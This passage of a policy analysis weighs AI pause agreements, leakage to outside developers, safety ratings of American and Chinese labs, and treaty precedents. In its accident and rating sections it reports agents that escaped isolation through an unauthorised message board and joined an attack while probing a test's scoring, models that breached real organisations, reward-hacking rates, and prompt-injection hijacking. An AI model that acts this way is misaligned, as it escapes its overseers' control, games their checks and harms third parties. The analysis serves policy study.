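The model's 15 percent risk is based on surveys of AI researchers. Its assumption that a pause removes all risk is harder to defend. A state that pauses can still win the race, so its "pause" is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a ban. Neither state can change its choice after seeing what the other does, and the race ends as soon as one of them succeeds.

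The result also depends on what governments believe about the danger. Roussel and colleagues think concern is rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. But a government can set up an institute without believing that a catastrophe would be several times as bad as winning would be good, and President Trump's response to Amodei in September suggests he puts more weight on winning.

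### The practical case for a wide lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the policy case for a wide lead by describing two possible futures. In one, the United States has enforced its chip controls and curbed distillation, and its models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces.

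Anthropic expects a close race to push American and Chinese companies to release models without prudent testing, and to make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. It cites evidence that Chinese labs publish few safety evaluations, but gives none that any lab becomes less careful as a rival gets closer. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from policies that hold back its Chinese competitors.

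Yet Anthropic also says there is no point in the competition at which one side has conclusively won. If that is right, being first by a few weeks is worth less than it is in the race models, and developers have less to gain by cutting corners to get there.

Anthropic expects a large lead to give the United States leverage to secure China's cooperation. A leader may instead have to offer something in exchange for cooperation. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower gives up a dangerous kind of technology. When the prize is large, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

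Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" parts of it to get safety right. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that this assumes the American government would want to use its lead that way. They see little sign that the Trump administration, which seeks "global AI dominance", cares whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Emery and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that it kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

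A wide lead may also provoke the follower. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They see reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI, since America and China both have nuclear weapons and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think war would be more likely if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. A less drastic danger is that China starts to race because it believes America is racing, though they do not think China is clearly racing now.

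Provoking a rival can cancel the benefit of a wider lead even without war. In the 2013 model, a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6 give the leader a safety level of 0.5. If chip controls widened the lead to 0.4 but raised enmity to 0.9, safety would fall to 0.44. A slowdown that narrowed the lead but reduced enmity could raise safety.

### What builds up during a pause

Belrose's warning about the end of a long pause is a version of the overhang argument. An overhang is the stock of chips and research methods that builds up while nobody trains larger models and that developers could then use all at once.

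Suppose the largest training run normally doubles in computing power every six months. After a two-year pause, a developer could train a model with 16 times as much computing power as the last one. The new model need not be more capable than the one that would have existed by then without a pause. But researchers would have missed the three models in between, trained with 2, 4 and 8 times the original computing power, in which they could have found problems while those were less serious. New methods can also build up during a pause if labs continue small experiments, as Anthropic is doing during its delay.

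The size of an overhang depends on what the pause restricts. Companies have less reason to order chips if they can't use them for larger models, although they still need chips to serve customers. An agreement could limit chip purchases too, or let training runs grow in steps with time to study each new model. Under either rule, companies would still store up some methods for later use. But researchers often can't tell whether a method works at large scale until they try it there, so some of these methods may prove useless.

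The argument also assumes that capabilities build up faster than safety. Stafford and colleagues assume nearly the reverse. In their model, a state that waits learns to deploy the same capability more safely. A pause may look more like this if safety researchers can learn a lot from existing AI systems, and more like an overhang if they need new systems to make progress.

In a partial agreement, members can also use the chips and methods they stored up to regain some of their lead. Suppose they pause for six months while their computing power doubles. At the earlier estimate of 3.25 months of lead per doubling, they could regain about half of the lost time once they had trained a larger model. An opponent of the agreement therefore can't claim both that the overhang is very large and that members permanently lose their whole lead. But members would make that jump when outsiders were unusually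 close and the pressure to use the new model before understanding it was greatest.

### What the models leave open

A government can't use any of these models to estimate how much danger a lost month would add, because nobody knows how to convert months into the models' units of capability. If a nine-month lead is worth 0.1 in the 2013 model, the leader is already reckless and can't get much worse. If the same lead is worth 2, the leader could lose half of it without becoming less careful. Enmity is just as hard to measure, and an agreement might change it.

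The models also assume that developers know how to make AI safer and how much performance they would give up by doing so. The MIRI Technical Governance Team says that no one yet knows how to make superintelligence safer.

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether AI developers do less safety work as rivals get closer. A direct test would require records of how long each company tested its models, which tests it dropped, and what it believed about its competitors at the time. Outside evaluators with the continuing access that Amodei has proposed could collect such records, but comparing them across companies would mean sharing information the companies keep from one another.

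## Whether developers outside an agreement would be less careful

Some developers take more care than others, however close their rivals are. When outsiders replace 30 percent of the work that members give up, total risk rises under the volume condition only if outsiders' work is more than 3.3 times as risky as members' work. Belrose and others expect outsiders to be less careful, but they don't say by how much. Several organisations have since compared what American, Chinese and European developers do.

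### What the ratings show

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine developers. Seven outside experts then graded the developers against fixed standards, each in their own fields. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for four of the six areas.

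| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI (US) | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind (US) | C | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta (US) | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI (US) | F | D- | F | D | F |
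| DeepSeek (China) | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | F | F | F | F | F |

The three leading American labs, which are the most likely members of an agreement, have the best overall grades. Among the other labs, though, nationality predicts grades poorly. The Chinese labs Z.ai and Alibaba rank above xAI overall, and above both xAI and Meta on current harms, which covers safety benchmarks and known incidents.

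The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. A developer that takes precautions in private gets little credit for them, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the institute's survey. The institute gave its experts a guide to Chinese regulation to make the comparison fairer but could not check the companies' claims. Companies also score higher on one indicator if they support a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, which is a political position as much as a safety practice. Grades can also change quickly. DeepSeek and xAI both had a D in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

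Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy focused on AI safety, tests models directly. Its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes a platform that tracks models from 15 developers for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Direct testing relies less on companies' own accounts, but it shows little about how they guard their models or supervise their staff. A model's measured risk can also rise because it has become more capable, even if its developer is as careful as before.

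### How their practices differ

All five American companies in the index have published a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but the three Chinese companies and Mistral have not. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed international safety commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has published its own plan for reducing risks, along with test results.

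A published framework may do little to restrain the developer that wrote it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The index's experts considered xAI's risk thresholds effectively non-binding because they aren't tied to release decisions.

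The difference in testing before release is clearer. Leading American labs publish results for dangerous capabilities and let some outsiders test their models. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners, at the US government's request, so that officials could assess it. But the federal testing scheme is voluntary and incomplete, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that its staff had been using a model broadly for some time before outsiders finished testing it.

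The index's experts found little or nothing to assess in the Chinese companies' testing. China's official checks focus on content, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says the authorities give less attention to catastrophic misuse or loss of control. It adds that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance matter. If so, how careful they are depends largely on what the state requires, and a change in Chinese policy could make several outside developers more careful at once.

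There are signs of such a change. Headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* report that the regulator drew attention to loss of control and AI-enabled biological risks in September, and that ByteDance has a new safety department. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank has also begun to test for cyber misuse, and found that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards.

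Developers' legal duties differ in kind between jurisdictions. The Californian and European laws deal with how developers manage risk, and the European law also covers Chinese models sold in Europe. One of China's recent rules, described in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, instead bans virtual partners and family members for minors.

Companies disclose too little for outsiders to compare how well they protect model weights from theft. It is easier to compare whether they publish the weights. The leading American labs keep their best models' weights private, while Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek have released some of their strongest models for anyone to download. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that releasing weights is irreversible, since users can remove the safeguards and run copies that nobody monitors.

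### American and third-country outsiders

A voluntary arrangement might also leave out some American companies. On the index's evidence, xAI would be the most worrying omission. The experts found no sign of a meaningful safety team there and criticised its Grok model for reportedly producing sexual images of children on a large scale.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, published results in December that show how much American developers differ. It measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that open-weight models from Z.ai, Moonshot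 and the American chipmaker Nvidia were also among the worst, but that Grok and Gemini Flash did worse.

Google did much better on another test, in which its Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest model to hijack with instructions hidden in text it was processing. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 94.3 percent for one of Nvidia's open models. A company can therefore be among the best on one measure and the worst on another, at least when the tests cover different models.

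No country other than the United States and China has a developer at the frontier. The Future of Life Institute included Mistral partly so that its index would cover Europe. A third country could more easily host an American or Chinese project than build its own. The United Arab Emirates is a plausible host because OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced plans in 2025 for a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. But the advanced chips for the campus need American export licences, so the US government could block a project there.

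If an American lab moved to a country outside the agreement, it would take its staff and methods with it. Its work might not be much riskier than before, apart from the risks of losing legal oversight and coming under the host government's influence. A new developer whose staff had never run a large training project could be much more dangerous.

### Accidents at the leading labs

METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. Lawfare blames the attack on a sloppily built test environment.

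At the end of July, Anthropic also disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are the two highest-rated developers in the index, but their grades don't reflect either disclosure because the index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

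How the incidents affect the risk ratio depends on whether they could have happened at any lab. An observer who had put outsiders' risk at 3 units for every unit of members' risk might raise the members' figure to 1.5 after the incidents. The ratio would then fall from 3 to 2, and the leakage rate above which an agreement does harm would rise from 33 to 50 percent. But if current training methods produce agents like these in any lab, the observer should raise both figures, and the ratio may not change.

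The lack of comparable reports from China doesn't show that Chinese labs are safer. American labs have run more capable agents on a larger scale, so they had more opportunity for this kind of accident, and they published accounts of what went wrong. Chinese developers disclose much less, so counting only known accidents would make the companies that report them look less safe. The index's experts do, however, credit Alibaba with properly handling an incident in which its AI acted without permission.

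### Three dangers with different risk ratios

A less careful developer may lose control of its AI, fail to stop criminals from misusing it, or put it at the service of an authoritarian state. These dangers are separate, so a company can be worse than its rivals on one and no worse on another.

On loss of control, the best grade in the index is D+ and every Chinese developer fails. The difference is real, because the leading labs do more research on the problem and monitor their own systems more closely, but the experts considered even these labs' efforts entirely inadequate. Concordia AI concluded from its tests in early 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. For a much more capable system that nobody knows how to control, the ratio would be close to 1.

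Outsiders may also give the problem less priority. The Chinese think tank that tested coding models accepts that advanced AI could escape control, but Concordia AI reports that the think tank ranks this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thinks it is unlikely soon. This ranking could change as Chinese models become more capable, or after a serious accident.

Misuse is the strongest reason to expect a ratio above 1. In July, the British and American governments' testing institutes examined Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot then released the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports.

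However, K3 was worse at cyberattacks than the best American models. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in 6 and 7. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards so that the test would measure only ability. A criminal choosing between the public versions would find K3 less capable but also less likely to refuse.

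That gap in ability may not last. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Anthropic says the model came close to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back, on one test of building cyberattacks. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers could also get around GLM-5.3's safeguards fairly easily. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so these findings need independent confirmation, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found gaps in the previous version's safeguards.

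Even so, the extra risk from leakage may be smaller than these results suggest. Once criminals can download one capable model, a second of similar ability adds little to what they can do. Leakage adds most to the danger when it leads to the earlier release of the first open model with a new harmful ability, because defenders then have less time to prepare.

Chinese developers may also stop releasing their best models openly as they near the frontier. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights on safety grounds. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believes no Chinese lab had publicly done this before. CNAS (2026) cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry has talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the best models. However, Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on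 open weight models* infers from earlier releases, including K3, that Beijing did not consider them an unacceptable risk.

The third danger depends less on how careful a developer is than on who controls the developer. Better control over AI makes accidents less likely, but it also gives an authoritarian government AI that follows its orders more reliably. China Media Project argues that the Communist Party's political goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". For someone who mainly fears the Party's use of AI, the ratio for Chinese developers could be very high even if their laboratories were perfectly safe.

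The ratio would be much lower for a European outsider or an American one such as xAI. The ratio also depends on how much one trusts the members' governments. Since 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all reversed earlier bans on military use of their models. The index's experts criticised Anthropic over a reported link to an American strike on a school, which killed many civilians.

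### Whether the evidence supports a number

None of these sources provides a risk ratio. In the index, the three leading American labs average 2.32 points and the three Chinese companies average 0.74, a ratio of about 3.1. But grade points do not measure the chance of a catastrophe, and the ratio depends on the scale used. Gray Swan's results would give a ratio of almost 80 between Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but that would not show that Google's work is 80 times as dangerous.

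The evidence supports a ratio above 1 for misuse as long as Chinese labs continue to publish capable models with weak safeguards. There is also some reason to expect a ratio above 1 for loss of control, though probably a smaller one. The overall ratio depends on how much each danger contributes to the risk from members' work. Suppose the ratio is 1.2 for loss of control and 3 for misuse, leaving authoritarian use aside. If loss of control makes up 80 percent of the risk, the overall ratio is 1.56, and an agreement does harm only if leakage exceeds 64 percent. If misuse makes up 80 percent, the ratio is 2.64 and the threshold falls to 38 percent.

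An agreement could also change the ratio. Several people at a conference in Shanghai told the Asia Society that American limits on computing power leave Chinese labs with less for safety testing. Chinese companies want those limits lifted, so the complaint may be self-serving, but it is plausible. If chip controls cut leakage from 40 to 30 percent, they would reduce the harm from leakage unless they made outsiders' work more than a third riskier.

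## How partial arms and environmental treaties affected states that stayed out

A carbon price mainly changes what companies do. An AI agreement would also depend on outside governments, which could fund their own project, block one or decide to join. Important states stayed out of several arms and environmental agreements, and their behavior is the best available evidence of how governments respond to other countries' restraint.

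| Agreement | What it restricts | Outsiders considered here |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Taiwan |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear tests anywhere except underground | France and China |
| Mine Ban Convention (1997) | Anti-personnel landmines | The United States, Russia and China |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | Exports of missiles and missile technology | China |
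| US renunciation (1969) and Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Biological weapons | The Soviet Union, which later joined and cheated |

### Trade bans and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosols and electronics production. If members had agreed only to stop making CFCs, production could have moved to countries outside the agreement. The negotiators therefore banned trade in these chemicals between members and non-members, and members later extended the ban to some products that contain them.

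The ban applies to each chemical separately. Under the rules published by the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the protocol, a state counts as a non-party for a chemical until it accepts the limits on that chemical. A country therefore cannot join, refuse a later amendment and go on trading freely in the chemicals that the amendment covers. But members may trade with a non-party if they find that it fully complies with the limits and it has submitted data to show this. Several decisions address how to treat non-parties, including the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/17C* and one on whether this exemption applied to Colombia.

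Taiwan could not join the Montreal Protocol because most countries do not recognise it as a state, and it was unclear at first whether the protocol's trade ban covered it. In a British government memo, *Montreal Protocol*, Barrett (1993) noted that most of the trade articles in a draft European regulation now referred to "any State not party" instead of "non-Parties". Since Britain did not regard Taiwan as a state, the new wording left room to argue that the ban did not apply to Taiwan. British officials also considered whether world trade rules would allow a ban, and one concluded that they would allow it if Taiwan's policy on CFCs fell short of the protocol's.

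Taiwan phased out CFCs and several other controlled chemicals before 2010. Its exporters depended heavily on members' markets, so the threat of losing them was probably one reason. Other reasons were that chemical companies had developed substitutes and that an American law required warning labels on many goods made with CFCs, wherever they came from. Taiwan's government also wanted other countries to see it as a responsible member of the international community.

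Some of the substitutes were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Taiwan's HFC emissions rose from the equivalent of 663,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1993 to 2.3 million tonnes in 2001, then fell to 373,000 tonnes in 2011. Belrose expects AI labs to get around a limit on model size in a similar way.

Trade bans alone did not bring in every outsider. China and India joined only after richer members agreed in 1990 to help developing countries pay to comply. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, but nobody knows how many would have joined without the money.

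### Nuclear tests in the atmosphere

The 1963 test ban included no trade penalties. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but could continue them underground, as the French atomic energy agency explains (CEA 2026).

France and China refused to join the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France had moved its tests underground in the Sahara in 1961, but it resumed atmospheric testing in Polynesia in 1966. China exploded its first bomb in 1964. The two countries carried out more than 60 atmospheric tests after the treaty, compared with more than 400 by its three nuclear-armed members before it.

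The treaty probably did not cause any of those 60 tests. Both countries had started their weapons programmes before 1963 because they wanted bombs of their own. They were free riding, and leakage was close to zero. Radioactive fallout still declined sharply, because the members had done most of the testing.

France stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1974, after years of protest. Greenpeace boats delayed the 1972 tests by several weeks, and SIPRI's *French Nuclear Tests in the Atmosphere* (1974) describes the 1973 protests as particularly vigorous. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice, which told France in June 1973 to avoid tests that dropped fallout on their territory while the case continued. France ignored the order, but later announced that the 1974 series would be its last in the atmosphere. In December 1974, the court ruled in *Nuclear Tests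 (New Zealand v. France)* that it had nothing left to decide.

NZHistory, a New Zealand government website, says that protests forced the French tests underground. That is plausible, but by then France had also learned how to test beneath its Pacific atolls. Testing underground let it satisfy its critics and keep developing weapons, and it continued until 1996. The treaty helped by making atmospheric tests look illegitimate, though fallout would have angered people in the Pacific even without the treaty.

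China, which had called the treaty a fraud, tested in the atmosphere until October 1980. It faced no comparable court case. It had been testing underground since 1969, so it too had an alternative by the time it stopped. The evidence that the treaty influenced its decision to stop is weak.

Tests by an outsider can also give members an excuse to abandon restraint. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended all their tests in 1958. France, which had not promised to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in 1960. Soviet leaders cited French tests when they resumed their own in September 1961, but this may have been only a pretext, since CEA attributes the end of the suspension to the worsening Cold War.

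A later suspension of nuclear testing had a better result. The Soviet Union stopped testing on its own in October 1991, and France, the United States and Britain followed within about a year, though China kept testing until 1996. But the Cold War was ending, which gave governments less reason to test.

### Landmines and the members who left

The Mine Ban Convention relies mainly on stigma. It had 166 members in December 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025), but the United States, Russia and China have never joined.

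For many years the United States came close to following the Mine Ban Treaty without joining it. It last laid anti-personnel mines on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War. It stopped exporting them in 1992, but the treaty cannot explain that decision because it did not exist until five years later. The campaign against landmines probably influenced both the decision and the treaty. American forces also fought few wars in which they needed minefields, and Washington long insisted on keeping mines to defend South Korea. Landmine Monitor (2025), a report by the campaign to ban mines, notes that the United States broke its own moratorium on exports when it supplied mines to Ukraine, which needed them, in 2024.

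China stopped exporting landmines in the 1990s and accepted a weaker agreement restricting hard-to-detect mines. It has said its stockpile is now below 5 million, while campaigners once estimated it at 110 million. Stigma may have contributed to the decline, but China may also have been disposing of old mines it no longer needed, and outsiders cannot check China's figure. Russia changed much less. Landmine Monitor lists it among the countries that still appear to produce mines and reports that it has used them widely.

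Russia's invasion of Ukraine then led some members to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August. All five border Russia. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that the three Baltic states completed their withdrawal in December and that no other humanitarian disarmament treaty has had as many departures. Finland and Poland were due to follow early in 2026. Doubts about American protection may also have contributed. According to the Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, the decision followed suggestions by the United States that it might attach conditions to its defence of NATO allies.

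These withdrawals show that members may abandon an agreement when a hostile neighbour stays outside, but they are not leakage, because the treaty did not cause Russia to lay mines. The withdrawal rules also gave these states a reason to leave early, because a member must give six months' notice and cannot leave while it is fighting a war. Ukraine, which cannot leave for that reason, claims that it can suspend some of its obligations during the conflict, although Landmine Monitor disputes this (UN News, 2025). An AI agreement with a similar rule might lose nervous members before any emergency. Six months' notice would also be about as long as the American lead over China in AI, by several estimates.

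### China's promises on missile exports

Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, which is roughly what a simple nuclear weapon requires. China is not a member, and the regime's guidelines have no legal force. In 1988 China supplied Saudi Arabia with medium-range missiles.

The United States then tried to make China follow the guidelines without joining. According to a Carnegie Endowment timeline (2001), Washington imposed sanctions over missile technology in 1991, and China agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines to end them. The timeline shows the same sequence again, with new sanctions in 1993 and a further Chinese promise in 1994. Between the two promises, China sold M-11 missiles to Pakistan, according to The National Interest's *China and Non-Proliferation*.

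The 1994 promise was more precise. China agreed not to transfer any missile "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. A seller can fit a missile with a heavy warhead and advertise a range below the limit, but the missile will fly further if the buyer fits a lighter one. The new wording covers such a missile whatever range the seller claims.

In November 2000 China promised not to give other countries any help in developing missiles of this kind. In return, the United States agreed to waive sanctions over past transfers to Pakistan and Iran and to let American companies launch satellites on Chinese rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*.

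These promises had some effect. American officials later said that China had mostly stopped selling complete missiles above the limit, but that Chinese companies still sold parts and technology. The Arms Control Association's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* says that China often read its missile commitments in a narrow, legalistic way. China applied to join the regime in 2004, but the members did not admit it. In 2024, Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's *The Hague Code of Conduct and China* described Chinese missile proliferation as an enduring concern.

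The Missile Technology Control Regime gave the United States a standard to demand of China, but the pressure to meet it came from American sanctions and the satellite business. China's wish for better relations with Washington probably also mattered. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* reports that the pressures on China to join non-proliferation efforts later weakened.

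Ordinary leakage is also possible under the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), since a buyer refused by members can turn to an outsider. North Korea sold missiles and the technology to make them to Iran, Pakistan and others. But members might have refused many of those buyers even without the MTCR, so nobody knows how many of the sales the regime caused.

### The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

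The best evidence for pessimism about partial agreements comes from the history of biological weapons. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was ending its offensive programme, and the country destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, says that Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their own programme at the end of 1971. A few months later they signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons.

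The Soviet biological weapons programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention from the day it took effect in 1975. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research and production facilities, and by 1990 its scientists had tested 13 agents and the systems to deliver them. In 1979, an accident at a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk spread anthrax through a residential area and killed at least 68 people, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

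The Soviet Union was thus an outsider while the United States restrained itself unilaterally, and later a treaty member that cheated. American restraint caused leakage only if it made the Soviet programme larger.

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, does not include Nixon's decision among the six factors that he thinks led to the Soviet expansion. He lists the programme that had existed since 1928, a civilian industry that could hide a larger programme, lobbying by influential scientists, the military's desire for new technology, its assessment of the threat from America and China, and its confidence that it could keep the work secret. Nixon's decision could still plausibly have contributed. Zilinskas argues that Soviet planners wanted weapons that their enemies did not know about and could not defend against, and an enemy that had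 closed its own programme might be easier to surprise.

The lobbying seems to have mattered a great deal. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West just as genetic engineering was becoming possible. He reportedly said that the Communist Party would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one new weapon. He and his allies argued that the Pentagon would use genetic engineering to create new diseases, so the Soviet Union had to do the same.

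Many Soviet officials seem to have believed that the American programme was still running. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the KGB had said so in briefings. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation visited American laboratories that were being converted to cancer research, and its leader complained that the visit had been superficial. Officials who expanded the Soviet programme because they thought America was cheating were responding to an imagined threat rather than taking advantage of American restraint.

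American intelligence may have encouraged that belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent told the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The White House found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

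In their 2012 book, quoted by the Bangor Daily News, Leitenberg and Zilinskas, the two historians who have studied this most closely, suggest that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax programme. Two years later, Leitenberg wrote that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the convention, based on his interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists. Both statements could be true if the false reports changed what the programme produced but not whether it existed. If the deception did have an effect, the false reports were to blame rather than the American restraint they accompanied.

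Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision might even have helped Soviet opponents of biological weapons, because Washington had said that the weapons had little military use. The Soviet programme was unproductive in the late 1960s, and one of its scientists later said that the military had considered ending it. Some officials thought nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. An active American programme would have given supporters of the Soviet programme a better argument.

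If the United States had continued its biological weapons programme, Soviet scientists would have had more to copy. Leitenberg found that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme before 1969. But some of the copying happened because the United States declassified so many documents. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, one Soviet bomblet closely resembled a declassified American design. Developers who agree to give up a dangerous line of AI research could make the same mistake by publishing their work.

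American restraint does not seem to have stopped the Soviet programme, and there is little evidence that it made the programme larger. That judgement is uncertain because Russia still keeps the relevant records secret. The Central Committee documents that Leitenberg has seen begin in 1986, long after the decision.

The treaty did make cheating easier in one respect. The United States and the Soviet Union had removed two parts of the British draft, a ban on research and on-site inspection. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) attributes the failure to detect the Soviet programme to the treaty's lack of verification and its reliance on states' own reports. Western governments learned much more only after the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected in October 1989. Even then, American and British officials pressed Soviet leaders as many as 15 times in 1990 and 1991 to close the programme,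 without success.

A failed treaty can still be better than none. If the Soviet biological weapons programme would have grown anyway, the Biological Weapons Convention and Nixon's decision to end the American offensive programme left the world with one large programme instead of two. But they also gave the Soviet Union a major advantage in biological weapons, which American nuclear weapons limited its ability to exploit. Members of an AI agreement would have no such protection if advanced AI gave its owner a way to overcome a rival's other defences.

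### Why outsiders are a poor comparison group

States choose whether to join a treaty, so the difference between members and outsiders does not show what the treaty achieved. Suppose eight states have already decided to destroy their mines and two want to keep theirs. If the eight join and the two stay out, only the outsiders will have mines, even though the treaty has changed nothing. In 2025 the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the Mine Ban Convention, though neither was likely to lay mines anyway.

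Political scientists disagree about how much of treaties' apparent success this explains. The best-known exchange concerns a promise by members of the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for foreign trade. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), von Stein found that states which made the promise behaved differently mainly because of the conditions that had led them to make it. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that a treaty can attract states that already intend to comply and still change what they do. They also argued that selection explained little of the difference between von Stein's results and Simmons's earlier ones.

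Negotiators add to the problem by writing terms that members can accept. A treaty may have excellent compliance because it requires little more than its members would have done anyway. The 1963 test ban left underground tests legal, so states could join without giving up nuclear testing.

States stayed out of these treaties for different reasons, so generalizing from their behavior can mislead in either direction. France and China stayed out of the test ban because they wanted to test, so their refusal to stop is little evidence of how a less determined outsider would have behaved. Taiwan complied with the Montreal Protocol, but it was outside because it could not join, and we can learn little from its case about how to persuade a government that objects to the rules. The states most likely to refuse an AI agreement are those that most want frontier AI or least trust the members, so they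 will probably resemble France in 1963 more than Taiwan in 1993.

Any estimate of how a treaty affected states that stayed out includes a guess about what they would have done without it. The guess is easier when a state's programme began long before the treaty, as the French and Chinese nuclear programmes did, and harder when the state acts in secret.

### Which pressures could work on AI

A footnote in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) says that non-parties to an AI treaty would need to be sufficiently cautious, behind, deterred or otherwise blocked. The Soviet biological programme met none of these conditions. The five histories suggest different ways to meet them.

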